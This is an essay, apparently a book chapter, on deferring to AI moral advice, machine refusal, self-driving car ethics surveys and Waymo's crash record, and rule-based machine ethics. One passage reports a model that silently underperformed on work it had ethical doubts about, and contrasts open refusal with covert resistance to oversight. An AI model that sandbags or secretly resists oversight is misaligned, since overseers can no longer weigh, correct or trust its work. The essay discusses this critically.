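Even without proof that a machine judges better, people have to decide what to do with its advice. Deference means accepting a judgement because of who or what made it, without being convinced by the reasons. People often defer to doctors and accountants. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks whether a machine's output should replace a person's own reasons or be added to them.

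The case for replacement rests on track records. Suppose a program reads scans correctly 95% of the time and a doctor 80% of the time, that each scan has a yes-or-no answer, and that their errors are independent. In 100 scans they will disagree on about 23, and the program will be right on 19 of those. A doctor who always accepts the program's answer will be right on 95 scans, but one who overrules it in a random half of their disagreements will be right on only 87 or 88. Combining one's own judgement with a better judge's can therefore make the result worse.

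But a doctor who could spot the four scans on which the program was wrong would get 99 right. So whether users should keep using their own reasons depends on whether those reasons can help them spot the machine's mistakes. Lange thinks they often can, because even a reliable machine may lack information that the user has. Its success may also lead users to assume that it has considered everything they know. If they drop their own reasons and the machine gives none, they will have a conclusion they don't understand.

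Lange therefore proposes treating the output of a reliable machine as a weighty reason among others. A user should withhold or reconsider deference in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the machine.
- There is evidence that the machine is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or machine disagrees.
- The user has a relevant reason that the machine has plausibly not considered.

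Otherwise the user defers. In ordinary cases this is close to the replacement Lange rejects, so the two differ mostly in the exceptions. To notice these exceptions, users have to keep thinking and maintain their skills. Lange believes few current systems meet the standard for deference, though some narrow medical imaging programs come close.

Lange's examples come from fields such as medicine and finance. The argument from track records cannot be made for contested moral questions, because nobody can supply a figure like the 95%. The exception for disagreement among authorities would also apply almost always, since ethicists disagree about both cases and principles. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* illustrates this with MedEthEx, an early program by the Andersons and a colleague that learned from a medical ethicist's judgements. The program could not learn from two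 ethicists who disagreed, so anyone who deferred to it would in effect be choosing which ethicist to follow.

It still makes sense to defer to a machine on the parts of a moral question where it has a track record. A family deciding about a relative's treatment can reasonably accept a well-tested program's estimate of the chance of recovery. A person may also have reason to distrust their own judgement in a particular case. For example, a father judging a dispute between his daughter and her classmate might sensibly give extra weight to the answer of a model that did not know which child was his.

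For the contested part, it is better to use the machine as a source of arguments. If the father learns from a model that he overlooked the classmate's apology, he can check this and change his mind because of the apology, without having to settle whether the model judges better than he does.

### Whether moral advice needs someone to stand behind it

Sparrow (2021) argues in *Why machines cannot be moral* that a machine's moral advice would lack something important even if it always matched the experts'. In the example, Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma. If the doctors do all they can, Zack will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. If they stop, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher, though he has often put his own family first, and he has left no instructions. Adam installs an app that accurately predicts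 what a panel of ethicists would advise, follows its advice, and sleeps easily that night.

Sparrow contrasts Adam with someone who uses an app to calculate mortgage payments and someone who follows a mechanic's advice about a car. Neither is doing anything foolish, but Adam is. Sparrow's explanation, which draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, goes roughly like this:

1. A moral dilemma belongs to the person who faces it. Someone else can do Adam's sums, but if the choice proves wrong, the remorse will be his.
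2. The weight of moral advice depends partly on the adviser's life and character. The same sentence can be profound from someone who has faced such a choice and banal on a tea towel.
3. To have this moral authority, an adviser must be able to stand behind the words, and others must be able to tell sincerity from glibness.
4. A machine has no life that could lend its words weight, and no face or body through which people could make that distinction.
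5. So a machine can offer moral advice only as a book does.

Sparrow adds that a machine cannot act ethically either, because its decisions are not its own in the way that Adam's decision is his, and that nobody can make sense of the idea of guilt ruining a machine's life.

If Sparrow is right, the studies that hid the source of the advice left out something that matters. Meincke and colleagues tested the effect of revealing it on 642 people. Before seeing any advice, 72.6% said they would rather hear from a human expert than an AI. Among those who read both pieces of advice, 53.2% preferred the human's when the sources were labelled and 46.3% did when they weren't. The labels therefore made some difference, but less than reading the advice did. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies, with over 2,600 participants, in which people trusted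 human moral advisers more than artificial ones. These preferences fit Sparrow's account, but simple prejudice against machines would also produce them.

In *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, Gogoshin (2023) changes the example. An AI called Hal has spent so long with Adam that it can predict most of his choices. Adam has thought hard about his father but cannot decide, and he is running out of time. He considers flipping a coin, then wonders who knows him well enough to advise him. Hal infers from its data that he needs help and offers advice. Adam agrees on reflection that Hal is best placed to give it, and accepts that he will have to live with whatever he decides. Gogoshin expects readers to find nothing to criticise in this version, and that seems right. The original Adam was at fault because he did not think about the decision and because he believed he had handed over his responsibility.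 He would have deserved the same criticism if he had blindly obeyed a wise uncle.

However, the new example does not show that Hal judges well, because Hal is good at predicting what Adam would choose and so would reproduce any mistake in his values. Gogoshin accepts that a good adviser should also raise considerations the person has missed, and argues that people can take these seriously without knowing who raised them. For example, someone might read a message on a tea towel, think it over and decide to live by it.

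This answers Sparrow's claim about authority when people can assess the advice for themselves. Sparrow accepts that anyone can usefully explain an ethical theory, and a point about Zack's interests is no worse when a machine makes it. The claim is more convincing for advice that depends on experience. A woman who has agreed to end her own father's treatment can tell Adam what it has been like to live with that choice. A language model can repeat what such people have written but cannot confirm it from its own experience.

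Gogoshin also questions the link between remorse and morality, since a machine might notice what matters and act on it without feeling guilt. That may be enough for it to behave well reliably, but it would not make the machine answerable to the person it harmed, which is much of what people want from remorse.

### Machines that refuse on moral grounds

People can ignore an app's advice, but they may not have that choice when a machine acts on its own moral judgement. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) discusses the most common case, in which a machine refuses an order. A robot guide dog should not obey the command to go when a driver is running a red light. An assistant might refuse to send phishing emails or to bring beer to an alcoholic. The paper argues that such refusals are responsible only if the machine can justify them and people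 can override at least some of them.

In their design, the machine asks whether an order is feasible, then whether it is safe, whether it breaks a legal or moral norm, and whether it would disrupt more important work. To avoid questioning every order, the machine could run these checks only when something triggers them, such as a low battery or a sign of a moral problem. If it refuses, it gives its reasons, and these determine whether the user may insist:

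| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| Danger to the user | Yes |
| Danger to other people or the surroundings | No |
| Danger to the machine | In an emergency |
| The task is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| The machine has more efficient things to do | In an emergency |

To override a refusal, the user must show they have the authority and accept liability for the result. If the objection is moral or legal, the user must also argue the point with the machine first. Slavkovik and colleagues justify this by treating machines as tools that extend a person's will.

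The scheme gives people a way to correct a machine whose moral judgement nobody can verify, but it sets the wrong limits on what users may override. A user may not override a refusal that protects bystanders, because the bystanders have not agreed to the risk. The people who would receive the phishing emails have not agreed to it either, yet the table lets a user insist on sending them. Accepting liability afterwards would not protect the recipients. A better rule would depend on who bears the harm, whether or not the harm is physical. The alcoholic could then overrule the robot about his own beer, but the fraudster could not make a machine send the emails.

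Developers of language models have also limited how far their models may act on their own moral judgement. Since October 2026, OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has been founded on faithfulness to human intent. Models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people value. That leaves them little room to impose their own moral views. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lets a model decline a task as a conscientious objector but forbids it to resist human oversight through deception or sabotage. One reason Anthropic gives is that people cannot yet verify whether an AI's values and judgement are good enough to justify more independence.

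This caution has a drawback if a model really does judge better than the people overseeing it. But open refusal keeps most of the benefit of its better judgement, since the model can still withhold its help and state its objection, and people can consider whether it is right. They lose that opportunity if the model resists secretly. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had silently done worse on some work it had ethical doubts about. Even if the doubts were sound, nobody could weigh or overrule them without first discovering that the work was poor.

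## What the public expects and how self-driving cars measure up

The public will share the road with self-driving cars whichever demand the makers try to meet. Researchers have asked people what a car should do when a death is unavoidable, which car they would buy, and how they judge a machine that has killed someone. Robotaxis have since driven hundreds of millions of miles, so people can now compare these expectations with the cars' driving record.

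### Cars that would sacrifice their passengers

In 2015 Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan ran six online surveys with a total of 1,928 participants in the United States. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reproduces their 2016 paper. In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But in the second survey, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

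Participants were much less keen to own a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more people. In the third survey, they imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they would be to buy a car, on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protects its passengers and 19 for one that minimises deaths. In the fourth survey, participants divided 100 points between ways of programming a car. Sacrificing the passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points when they judged what was moral, 50 when they judged how other people's cars should be programmed, and 33 when they judged which car they would buy themselves.

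Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because each person would like to ride in a car that protects its passengers while everyone else rides in cars that minimise deaths. A government could solve this by requiring all cars to minimise deaths, but participants mostly opposed such a law. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without the law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the law might cause more deaths than it prevented by delaying the adoption of cars that crash less often. The warning is plausible because a car very rarely has to choose between its passenger and a pedestrian, while ordinary crashes happen every day.

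The participants earned 25 cents each, did not represent the whole population and were not buying a real car. Robotaxis have also changed the question, since their passengers do not choose how the car is programmed. But the operator still has a commercial motive to favour the paying passenger over a pedestrian. If an operator did so, the buying preferences in these surveys would explain its decision but not justify it to the pedestrian.

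The surveys suggest that many people already have a standard for moral superiority, which is causing the fewest deaths. Their reluctance to buy a car that meets this standard is weak evidence against it, since people can think a tax is fair and still hope to avoid paying it.

### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, a website built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has offered crash dilemmas to visitors since 2016. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) describes the experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018 using data from the site. Each visitor sees 13 dilemmas in which a self-driving car cannot stop, and chooses which of two groups it will kill. The groups differ in at least two of nine respects, such as age, number, or whether they are crossing legally. About 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories made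 almost 40 million decisions.

Awad and colleagues measured how much each feature changed the chance of being spared, averaging over all the others. Being human instead of a pet raised it by 58 percentage points, belonging to the larger group by 51, and being young instead of old by 49. Obeying the law and having high social status each raised it by 35 points, being a woman instead of a man by 12, and being a pedestrian instead of a passenger by only 10.

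The preferences varied by region. Respondents in a cluster of mostly Far Eastern countries gave much less priority to sparing the young than respondents elsewhere did. The preference for sparing people of high status varied with a country's level of inequality. Awad and colleagues think policymakers should at least know about such differences, because people may reject rules that ignore them.

Critics object that the experiment counted answers and ignored the respondents' reasons. They hold that people should settle ethical questions by argument, and that a popular answer may be a common prejudice. At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, many people stayed at home and many hoarded toilet paper, but counting them would not show which behaviour was reasonable.

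The preference for sparing high-status people supports the critics most clearly. An operator could not justify killing a poor pedestrian instead of a rich one by saying that most respondents would have done the same. The objection is weaker against Awad and colleagues, who ask policymakers to be aware of public preferences, than against anyone who would program the results into a car. Brändle and Schmidt, who want rules for cars to rest on shared moral commitments, could start from such results, but they would expect people to revise some of their preferences.

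Ignoring reasons also makes the answers hard to interpret. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray suspected that some of the preferences came from forcing people to choose. In a study of 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, 96.1% preferred cars that save children over cars that save the elderly. When Bigman and Gray added the option of treating both equally, only 22.2% chose the children and 77.3% chose equality. The equality option was the only one that did not mention killing, so some participants may have thought that nobody would die. Bigman and Gray reworded it for another study, of 843 Americans, and 61.1% still chose equality between young and old. By contrast, 81.6% wanted the car to save the larger number of people even when they could choose equality.

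Awad and colleagues replied that the Moral Machine had let 585,531 visitors use sliders to correct the preferences inferred from their choices. Nearly all moved at least one slider, but the strong preferences remained strong. Paulo and colleagues answer that these visitors may have wanted to be consistent with the choices they had just made. They also point out that "equality" is ambiguous. It could mean the car ignores people's ages, or that it chooses at random, which would often kill more people than necessary. The researchers might have been able to tell these views apart if they had asked participants for their reasons.

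### How people judge a car that has killed someone

The surveys above asked what a car should do. *Humans, machines, and double standards?* (2023), by psychologists at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, examines how people judge a crash afterwards. In the study, 360 people read about unavoidable crashes in which the vehicle hit either an obstacle, killing the person inside, or one, two or five pedestrians. Some participants read that a person was driving, and others that the vehicle was autonomous. They rated each action from 1 (very reprehensible) to 6 (very justifiable).

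Participants rated the human driver's actions 3.64 on average and the autonomous car's 3.18, although the actions were the same. A second experiment, with 755 people, found a similar gap, 3.39 against 2.86. In both experiments, participants gave higher ratings to actions that saved more lives, whether a person or a machine was driving. They seem to have judged both by much the same principles but given the machine lower ratings overall.

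Self-sacrifice does not seem to explain the gap. A driver who hits the obstacle gives up his own life, while a car that does so gives up someone else's, but the human driver also got higher ratings for hitting the pedestrians, and the second experiment found no sign that self-sacrifice made a difference. The psychologists suggest that people are generally averse to machines making life-and-death decisions, as Bigman and Gray had reported in 2018. They also suggest that participants could more easily imagine the driver's inner conflict, and may have taken into account that drivers decide in a split second while makers program cars in advance. If the last explanation is right, the lower ratings reflect the argument from advance choice and not just prejudice.

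Neither experiment gave participants the driver's or the car's reasons, so the results do not show whether reasons would have narrowed the gap. When the psychologists gave the software a name, introducing it as an intelligent driving system called "Alina", the car's average rating rose from 2.86 to 3.11, which closed almost half the gap. They also cite a 2019 study by Young and Monroe in which describing a car's decision in terms of thoughts and feelings made people's blame of the car more like their blame of a human driver.

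A name does not justify running someone over. If a name can still make a death seem more justifiable, then lower blame after an explanation would not show that the explanation was good. To test whether people respond to justifications, researchers would have to compare good reasons with bad ones that sound equally pleasant, and see whether only the good ones reduce blame.

### Machines that keep other people's rules

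People may object less to a machine that applies rules than to one that makes them. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments on moral compliance, none of which involved cars. In the first four, participants read about a company that had put either an AI system or an executive in charge of keeping its business ethical. The AI and the executive had completed the same ethical training and did the same work. Participants also read that the company could profit by cutting corners.

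Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how willing they would be to buy from the company. In the third experiment, the score also included how appropriate they found the arrangement.

| Experiment | Participants | Company | AI in charge | Executive in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 259 adults | Athletic shoes | 4.88 | 4.53 |
| 2 | 396 students | Milk | 5.14 | 4.64 |
| 2 | (same students) | T-shirts | 4.86 | 4.48 |
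| 3 | 299 adults | Bank | 5.24 | 4.21 |
| 4 | 601 adults | Athletic shoes, nothing known against the AI or executive | 4.85 | 4.53 |
| 4 | (same adults) | Athletic shoes, AI or executive had put profit before ethics | 3.49 | 3.19 |

In experiments 2 and 4, each participant read only one version of the story. The AI scored better every time, usually by a third to half a point.

Nyilasy and colleagues think the AI did better because people suspect it less of ulterior motives. In the third experiment, participants rated the AI's ulterior motives at 3.02 and the executive's at 4.36, and a statistical analysis linked this difference to their higher opinion of the company. The fourth experiment tested the explanation more strictly by telling half the participants that the AI or the executive had previously put financial gain ahead of ethical guidelines. The researchers expected this news to remove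 the AI's lead if motives explained it. The news made people much less willing to buy, but the AI led by about 0.3 points with or without it.

Nyilasy and colleagues reply that the news did not make the two equally suspect, since participants still attributed stronger ulterior motives to the executive. The theory could therefore still be right, but this does not confirm it, because the AI's lead might also come from, for instance, a belief that machines are more thorough.

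The fifth experiment compared compliance with moral decision-making. Its 302 American participants read about a clothing company that wanted to avoid forced labour in its supply chain. Some read that the company had already adopted outside standards and needed someone to apply them, while others read that it had no standards and needed someone to decide what they should be. Participants used a slider to show whether a person called Everett (0) or an AI called Evalu8 (100) would produce more ethical results.

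The average was 46.9 for applying the standards and 34.5 for deciding them, so people trusted the AI more with compliance than with decisions, as Nyilasy and colleagues had predicted. Both averages were on Everett's side of the midpoint, but the first was close enough to 50 that chance could explain the difference. Participants as a group therefore had no clear preference for the AI even when it only applied the standards. When explaining their answers, 35% of the compliance group mentioned the AI's lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18% of the decision-making group. About half of the decision-making group said moral decisions needed a human.

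The finding that people prefer AI for moral compliance may depend on who the human alternative is. In the first four experiments, it was an executive at a company that stood to gain from lax standards, and Nyilasy and colleagues deliberately chose settings that would raise suspicion. People might not prefer a machine to an independent inspector.

Even with this qualification, the experiments suggest that people will more readily accept a machine that is superior at following rules than one said to have better judgement. They also suggest a way to divide the work of justification, in which the people who chose the rules would have to defend them and the machine would need only a reliable record showing that it had applied them. This division fits everyday driving less well, because a car behind a cyclist often has to weigh considerations that no rule settles.

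### School buses and the belief that machines obey

Robotaxis are a test of whether machines follow the rules. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles run by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The agency had identified many incidents in which Waymo cars passed stopped school buses with red lights flashing or stop arms out.

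Waymo finished installing a software fix on 17 November 2025. But Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes an NHTSA filing that dates "a majority" of the school bus incidents after the fix. The agency's query will examine whether the fix was adequate, and is not a finding against Waymo. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

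Without the total number of incidents, which is not public, and a rate for human drivers on the same streets, nobody can say whether the cars break this rule more often than people do. The incidents do show a weakness in the reasoning of Nyilasy's participants, because a lack of temptation makes a machine better at compliance only if it also recognises when a rule applies. A car has no ulterior motive for passing a school bus and is never in a hurry to get to work, but it may still pass one because its software misjudges the situation.

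### How much safer the cars would have to be

Slotkin (2026), a neurosurgeon, argues in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that people want self-driving cars to be almost perfect. The essay starts with a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that left traffic signals dark across a third of the city. Some Waymo cars stopped at junctions to wait for confirmation from remote staff, and this made the news. Waymo reported that its cars had got through more than 7,000 dark junctions, and none crashed. About 115 Americans die on an average day in crashes involving human drivers, and few of those deaths get as much attention.

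Slotkin blames nearly every driver's belief that they are better than average. They compare a self-driving car with an idealised version of themselves. For instance, someone who thinks she crashes half as often as the average driver will see no personal benefit in a car that is 40% safer than average.

Some of these drivers are right, however. If a small number of drunk or reckless drivers cause a large share of crashes, most people crash less often than the average. Asking for a margin of safety is also reasonable while the evidence is uncertain. The blocked junctions caused real problems for other people too, even though crash counts do not include them. The public judges badly when it overlooks 115 deaths a day, but that does not mean everyone should accept a self-driving car as soon as it crashes less often than the average driver.

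### The robotaxi crash record

Waymo publishes the most detailed record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares their crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with the number it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

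| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% |

On these figures, an average driver is involved in an injury crash more than five times as often as a Waymo car. Even a driver who crashes a third as often as average would be in more injury crashes than the car. Waymo's record also shows no sign that its fleet saves passengers at the expense of people outside, which is one worry about self-driving cars. All three groups of vulnerable road users, including pedestrians and cyclists, suffered far fewer injuries.

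Crash reports for self-driving cars and human drivers aren't directly comparable. Operators have to report even trivial contact to NHTSA, but many human drivers never tell the police about a crash. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. It makes no such correction for serious injuries, which probably favours human drivers in the comparison. It also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This matters because human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

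Waymo's researchers have described their methods in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, starting when its cars had driven 7.1 million miles. The underlying crash reports are public, so other researchers can repeat the calculations. Waymo says no perfect like-for-like comparison exists.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, published its own study in July 2026. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports its finding that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The institute's rate for Waymo is about twice the company's own rate of injury crashes, so it presumably also includes crashes that hurt nobody. A smaller reduction in those crashes would not contradict Waymo's figures.

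Other reports were more cautious. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception to the institute's result, but Waymo's figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, stresses that crash data for autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. The institute is also less of an outsider than "independent" suggests, since Waymo lists the institute's chief research officer among its safety research partners.

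The record also has gaps. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have reservations because the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways. The figures don't cover other companies' cars, and they group deaths with serious injuries. At 8 deaths per billion miles, the invented rate for fleet A in the licensing example, human drivers would be expected to cause about two deaths in 271 million miles, which is too few to compare death rates.

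Waymo's benchmark is also the average driver. The record shows that replacing typical traffic with these cars would prevent injuries, but it does not show that they drive as well as a careful person in every kind of place, such as outside a school.

### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives a preliminary account. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was empty. It turned left into 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one, went round the front and hurried across the road, emerging from behind a large SUV. The car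 braked from 17 mph but hit her. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

Waymo defended its car within days. In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the company says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so the lower speed could mean a bruise instead of a serious injury.

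The company did not give the model's inputs, but a rough calculation suggests that the claim is plausible. Suppose a person brakes as hard as the car but reacts later. If both slow down by 7 metres per second every second, which is hard braking, the car needs 3.6 metres to slow from 17 mph to 6 mph, and the person needs 1.3 metres to slow from 17 mph to 14 mph. To hit the girl at 14 mph, the person would have to start braking 2.3 metres later than the car, which is a delay of 0.3 seconds at 17 mph. A computer could easily react that much faster than a person.

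However, the comparison presumably assumes that the human driver was also doing 17 mph, and a careful driver might have been going more slowly. Suppose she was doing 10 mph when the girl appeared the same distance ahead, reacted 0.3 seconds later than the car and braked just as hard. She would travel 1.3 metres before braking and 1.4 metres while stopping. The total, 2.7 metres or slightly more, is well short of the 3.6 metres the car had for braking alone, so she would not have hit the girl. The result is the same for harder or softer braking, as long as the car and the driver brake equally hard. The car could also have stopped in time from 10 mph.

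The car had reasons to go slowly. When NHTSA opened its own investigation, it noted that school drop-off was under way and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency will examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" in that setting and kept to posted speed limits. The limit where the car hit the girl was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet before. The car's speed inside that zone matters because a car doing 17 mph covers 40 feet in 1.6 seconds.

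When the NTSB published its account in March, it had not yet determined the cause. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that, according to federal records, this was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child. Two cases are too few to show whether the cars have a particular problem with children.

### Whether a better average answers the person who was hit

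Waymo could tell the girl's parents that its cars injure 93% fewer pedestrians than human drivers would. This is a good reason to allow the cars on the road, and it applies to the girl too. Before she stepped out that morning, she was safer in a city with Waymo cars than she would have been if people had driven the same miles.

But her parents could accept all this and still have a complaint. A hospital with the lowest death rate in the country still owes an explanation to a patient whose surgeon left a swab inside her, because the surgeon neglected an easy precaution and the hospital's other successes don't excuse that. The girl's parents might similarly ask why the car was going 17 mph beside a line of vehicles that children might climb out of.

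An average also doesn't show who gets hurt. Some of the victims in the seven crashes that injured pedestrians might have been unharmed if a person had been driving, so those crashes are not simply what remains of the 93 after Waymo prevented the rest. Many other people who are unharmed today would have been injured if a person had been driving. Waymo can show that this second group is much larger, but it can't tell a particular victim whether she is in the first.

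Waymo's comparison with an attentive driver answers the parents better than its crash rate does, because the comparison concerns their daughter's collision. But it covers only the moments after she appeared. According to the summary in Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026), the company's position is that the car performed exactly as planned. If so, the parents need Waymo to justify the plan.

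Waymo might be able to give one. Slowing from 17 mph to 10 mph for 100 metres adds about nine seconds, and that morning there was no passenger to delay. But the company has to choose a policy for every street with stopped cars, and the delays add up. If rides became so slow that customers went back to human drivers, more pedestrians might be hurt. The parents could check that argument by asking how many streets the slower speed would apply to and how many customers Waymo would expect to lose. The argument is much weaker for the few streets around a school at drop-off time, where the delay would be small and children are likely to run into the road.

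A human driver who hits a child may be more careful afterwards, but other drivers will mostly carry on as before. Waymo can change the speed of its whole fleet near schools with one software update. If that update works better than the one for school buses, the company can tell the child's parents that all its cars now drive more safely near schools. No human driver can promise that about other drivers.

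## Machines that work from stated principles

After a collision, a company may have to work out what principle its car was following, if any. Some researchers instead start with moral principles or reasons, write them in a form a computer can use, and build a machine that derives its choices from them. In Moor's scheme, such a machine is an explicit ethical agent. Critics can then dispute a definite principle, but the machine still has to recognise when the principle applies.

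### Learning a principle from agreed cases

In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe software that learns a moral principle from cases on which ethicists agree. An ethicist enters two possible actions, says which is better and names the morally relevant features. Each feature corresponds to a prima facie duty, such as a duty to avoid harm. Each action gets a whole number for each duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it.

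Suppose a care robot reminds a patient to take a medicine that would make her slightly more comfortable, and she refuses. The robot can notify its supervisor or leave her alone. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, illustrate the method by scoring the options like this:

| Option | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the supervisor | 0 | 1 | −2 |
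| Don't notify | 0 | −1 | 2 |

Following two biomedical ethicists, the Andersons hold that the robot should not notify. GenEth subtracts the scores of the worse option from those of the better one, which gives 0 for harm, −2 for doing good and 4 for autonomy. It starts with a principle that ranks every action at least as high as every other, then raises the minimum scores until the principle no longer ranks the option the ethicist rejected as high as the better one. Here it only needs to raise the minimum for autonomy, so an action is at least as good as its alternative unless it does 4 points worse on autonomy.

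Suppose the ethicists agree that the robot should notify when a patient refuses a medicine that prevents serious harm. Notifying might score 2, 1 and −2, and not notifying −2, −1 and 2. The first principle gets this case wrong, because notifying again scores 4 points worse on autonomy. GenEth therefore has to add a clause and tighten the old one. Both cases fit the principle that an action is at least as good as its alternative if it scores better on avoiding harm, or if it scores no more than 3 points worse on either harm or autonomy.

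When the robot reports the second patient, it can cite the clause about avoiding harm and the case that the clause came from. A critic can dispute the scores, the clause or the ethicists' verdict. GenEth also detects a contradiction if an ethicist gives opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores. The ethicist then has to change a verdict, add a feature that distinguishes the cases, or use a wider range of scores.

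Hooker and Kim quote a principle that the Andersons' method produced from a fuller set of care cases. Under this principle, a health worker should challenge a patient's decision if it is not fully autonomous and involves either some harm or a severe loss of benefit.

A principle learned from few cases can have serious gaps. Anderson and Anderson give one that GenEth learned from six cases, for deciding whether a car should take control from its driver. One clause favours whichever option keeps the car in its lane better, and another favours whichever prevents more harm to people. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child. Steering the car back satisfies the first clause and leaving the driver alone satisfies the second, so the principle ranks hitting the child and missing the child as equally good. The Andersons acknowledge that six cases do not cover everything and expect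 more cases to refine the principle. Because the principle is explicit, a reader can find this gap before a car encounters the situation.

In a test of GenEth, five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, treatment decisions, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They agreed with the software on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question. They disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind about treatment.

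These figures overstate the software's performance because about 60% of the questions were cases it had learned from, and one of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed with every answer. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. This suggests that ethicists outside the project agree with most of the verdicts GenEth learned from. Only about 11 questions were new, so the test provides little evidence of how well the principles extend to unfamiliar cases.

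Hooker and Kim object that the method relies on moral intuitions, and that ethicists' intuitions may be no better than other people's. Their evidence is indirect, since it concerns whether ethicists behave as they say people should. They also object to scoring autonomy. Suppose a company's false testimony sends an innocent manager to prison and slightly benefits 10,000 shareholders. The violation of her autonomy would need a score of −10,001 to outweigh the benefit, but with only one shareholder, −2 would be enough.

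That would be a good objection to a machine that adds up scores, but GenEth does not. The Andersons argue that simple weights cannot capture how duties interact. A clause that permits only a small loss of autonomy rules out the false testimony no matter how many shareholders gain, unless another clause allows it.

The Andersons would not let machines make decisions on which ethicists disagree. Hooker and Kim reply that doing nothing is also a choice, as it is for the care robot.

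### Testing whether a rationale could be everyone's

Hooker and Kim want to replace the ethicists' verdicts with consistency tests taken from Kant. They start from the premise that people act for reasons, so they write each rule as an "action plan", which states the conditions that an agent treats as sufficient reason for an action. For example, a shopper's plan might be to steal a watch if he wants one and can get away with it.

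The central test asks whether the reasons would still hold if everyone who had them acted on them. Hooker and Kim express it in logic roughly as follows:

◇P [ C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x ( C(x) ⇒ A(x) ) ]

C(a) means that the reasons apply to agent a, and A(a) means that the agent acts. The last part means that everyone the reasons apply to acts the same way. P means that all this is physically possible, and ◇ means that the agent can rationally believe it is. The thief's plan fails because, if everyone who wanted a watch stole one when it was easy, shops would lock their watches away and stealing one would no longer be easy.

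Whether a plan passes the test depends on how its reasons are described, so Hooker and Kim require the plan to be as general as the agent's actual reasoning. Suppose an ambulance driver turns on the siren because heavy traffic will make him late for a meeting with his boss. Described that narrowly, the plan seems to pass, because few drivers are ever in exactly that position. But if he would also use the siren to collect his children on time, his real reason is that he needs to be punctual. If every ambulance driver acted on that reason, the city would crack down on the misuse of sirens.

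A plan must also respect other people's autonomy, so it must not interfere with their ethical action plans. If a woman plans to cross the street when no cars are coming, pulling her back from an empty road interferes with her plan, but pulling her out of the path of a car does not, because she never planned to cross in front of one. Among the actions that pass both tests, the agent should choose one that it can rationally believe will do the most good.

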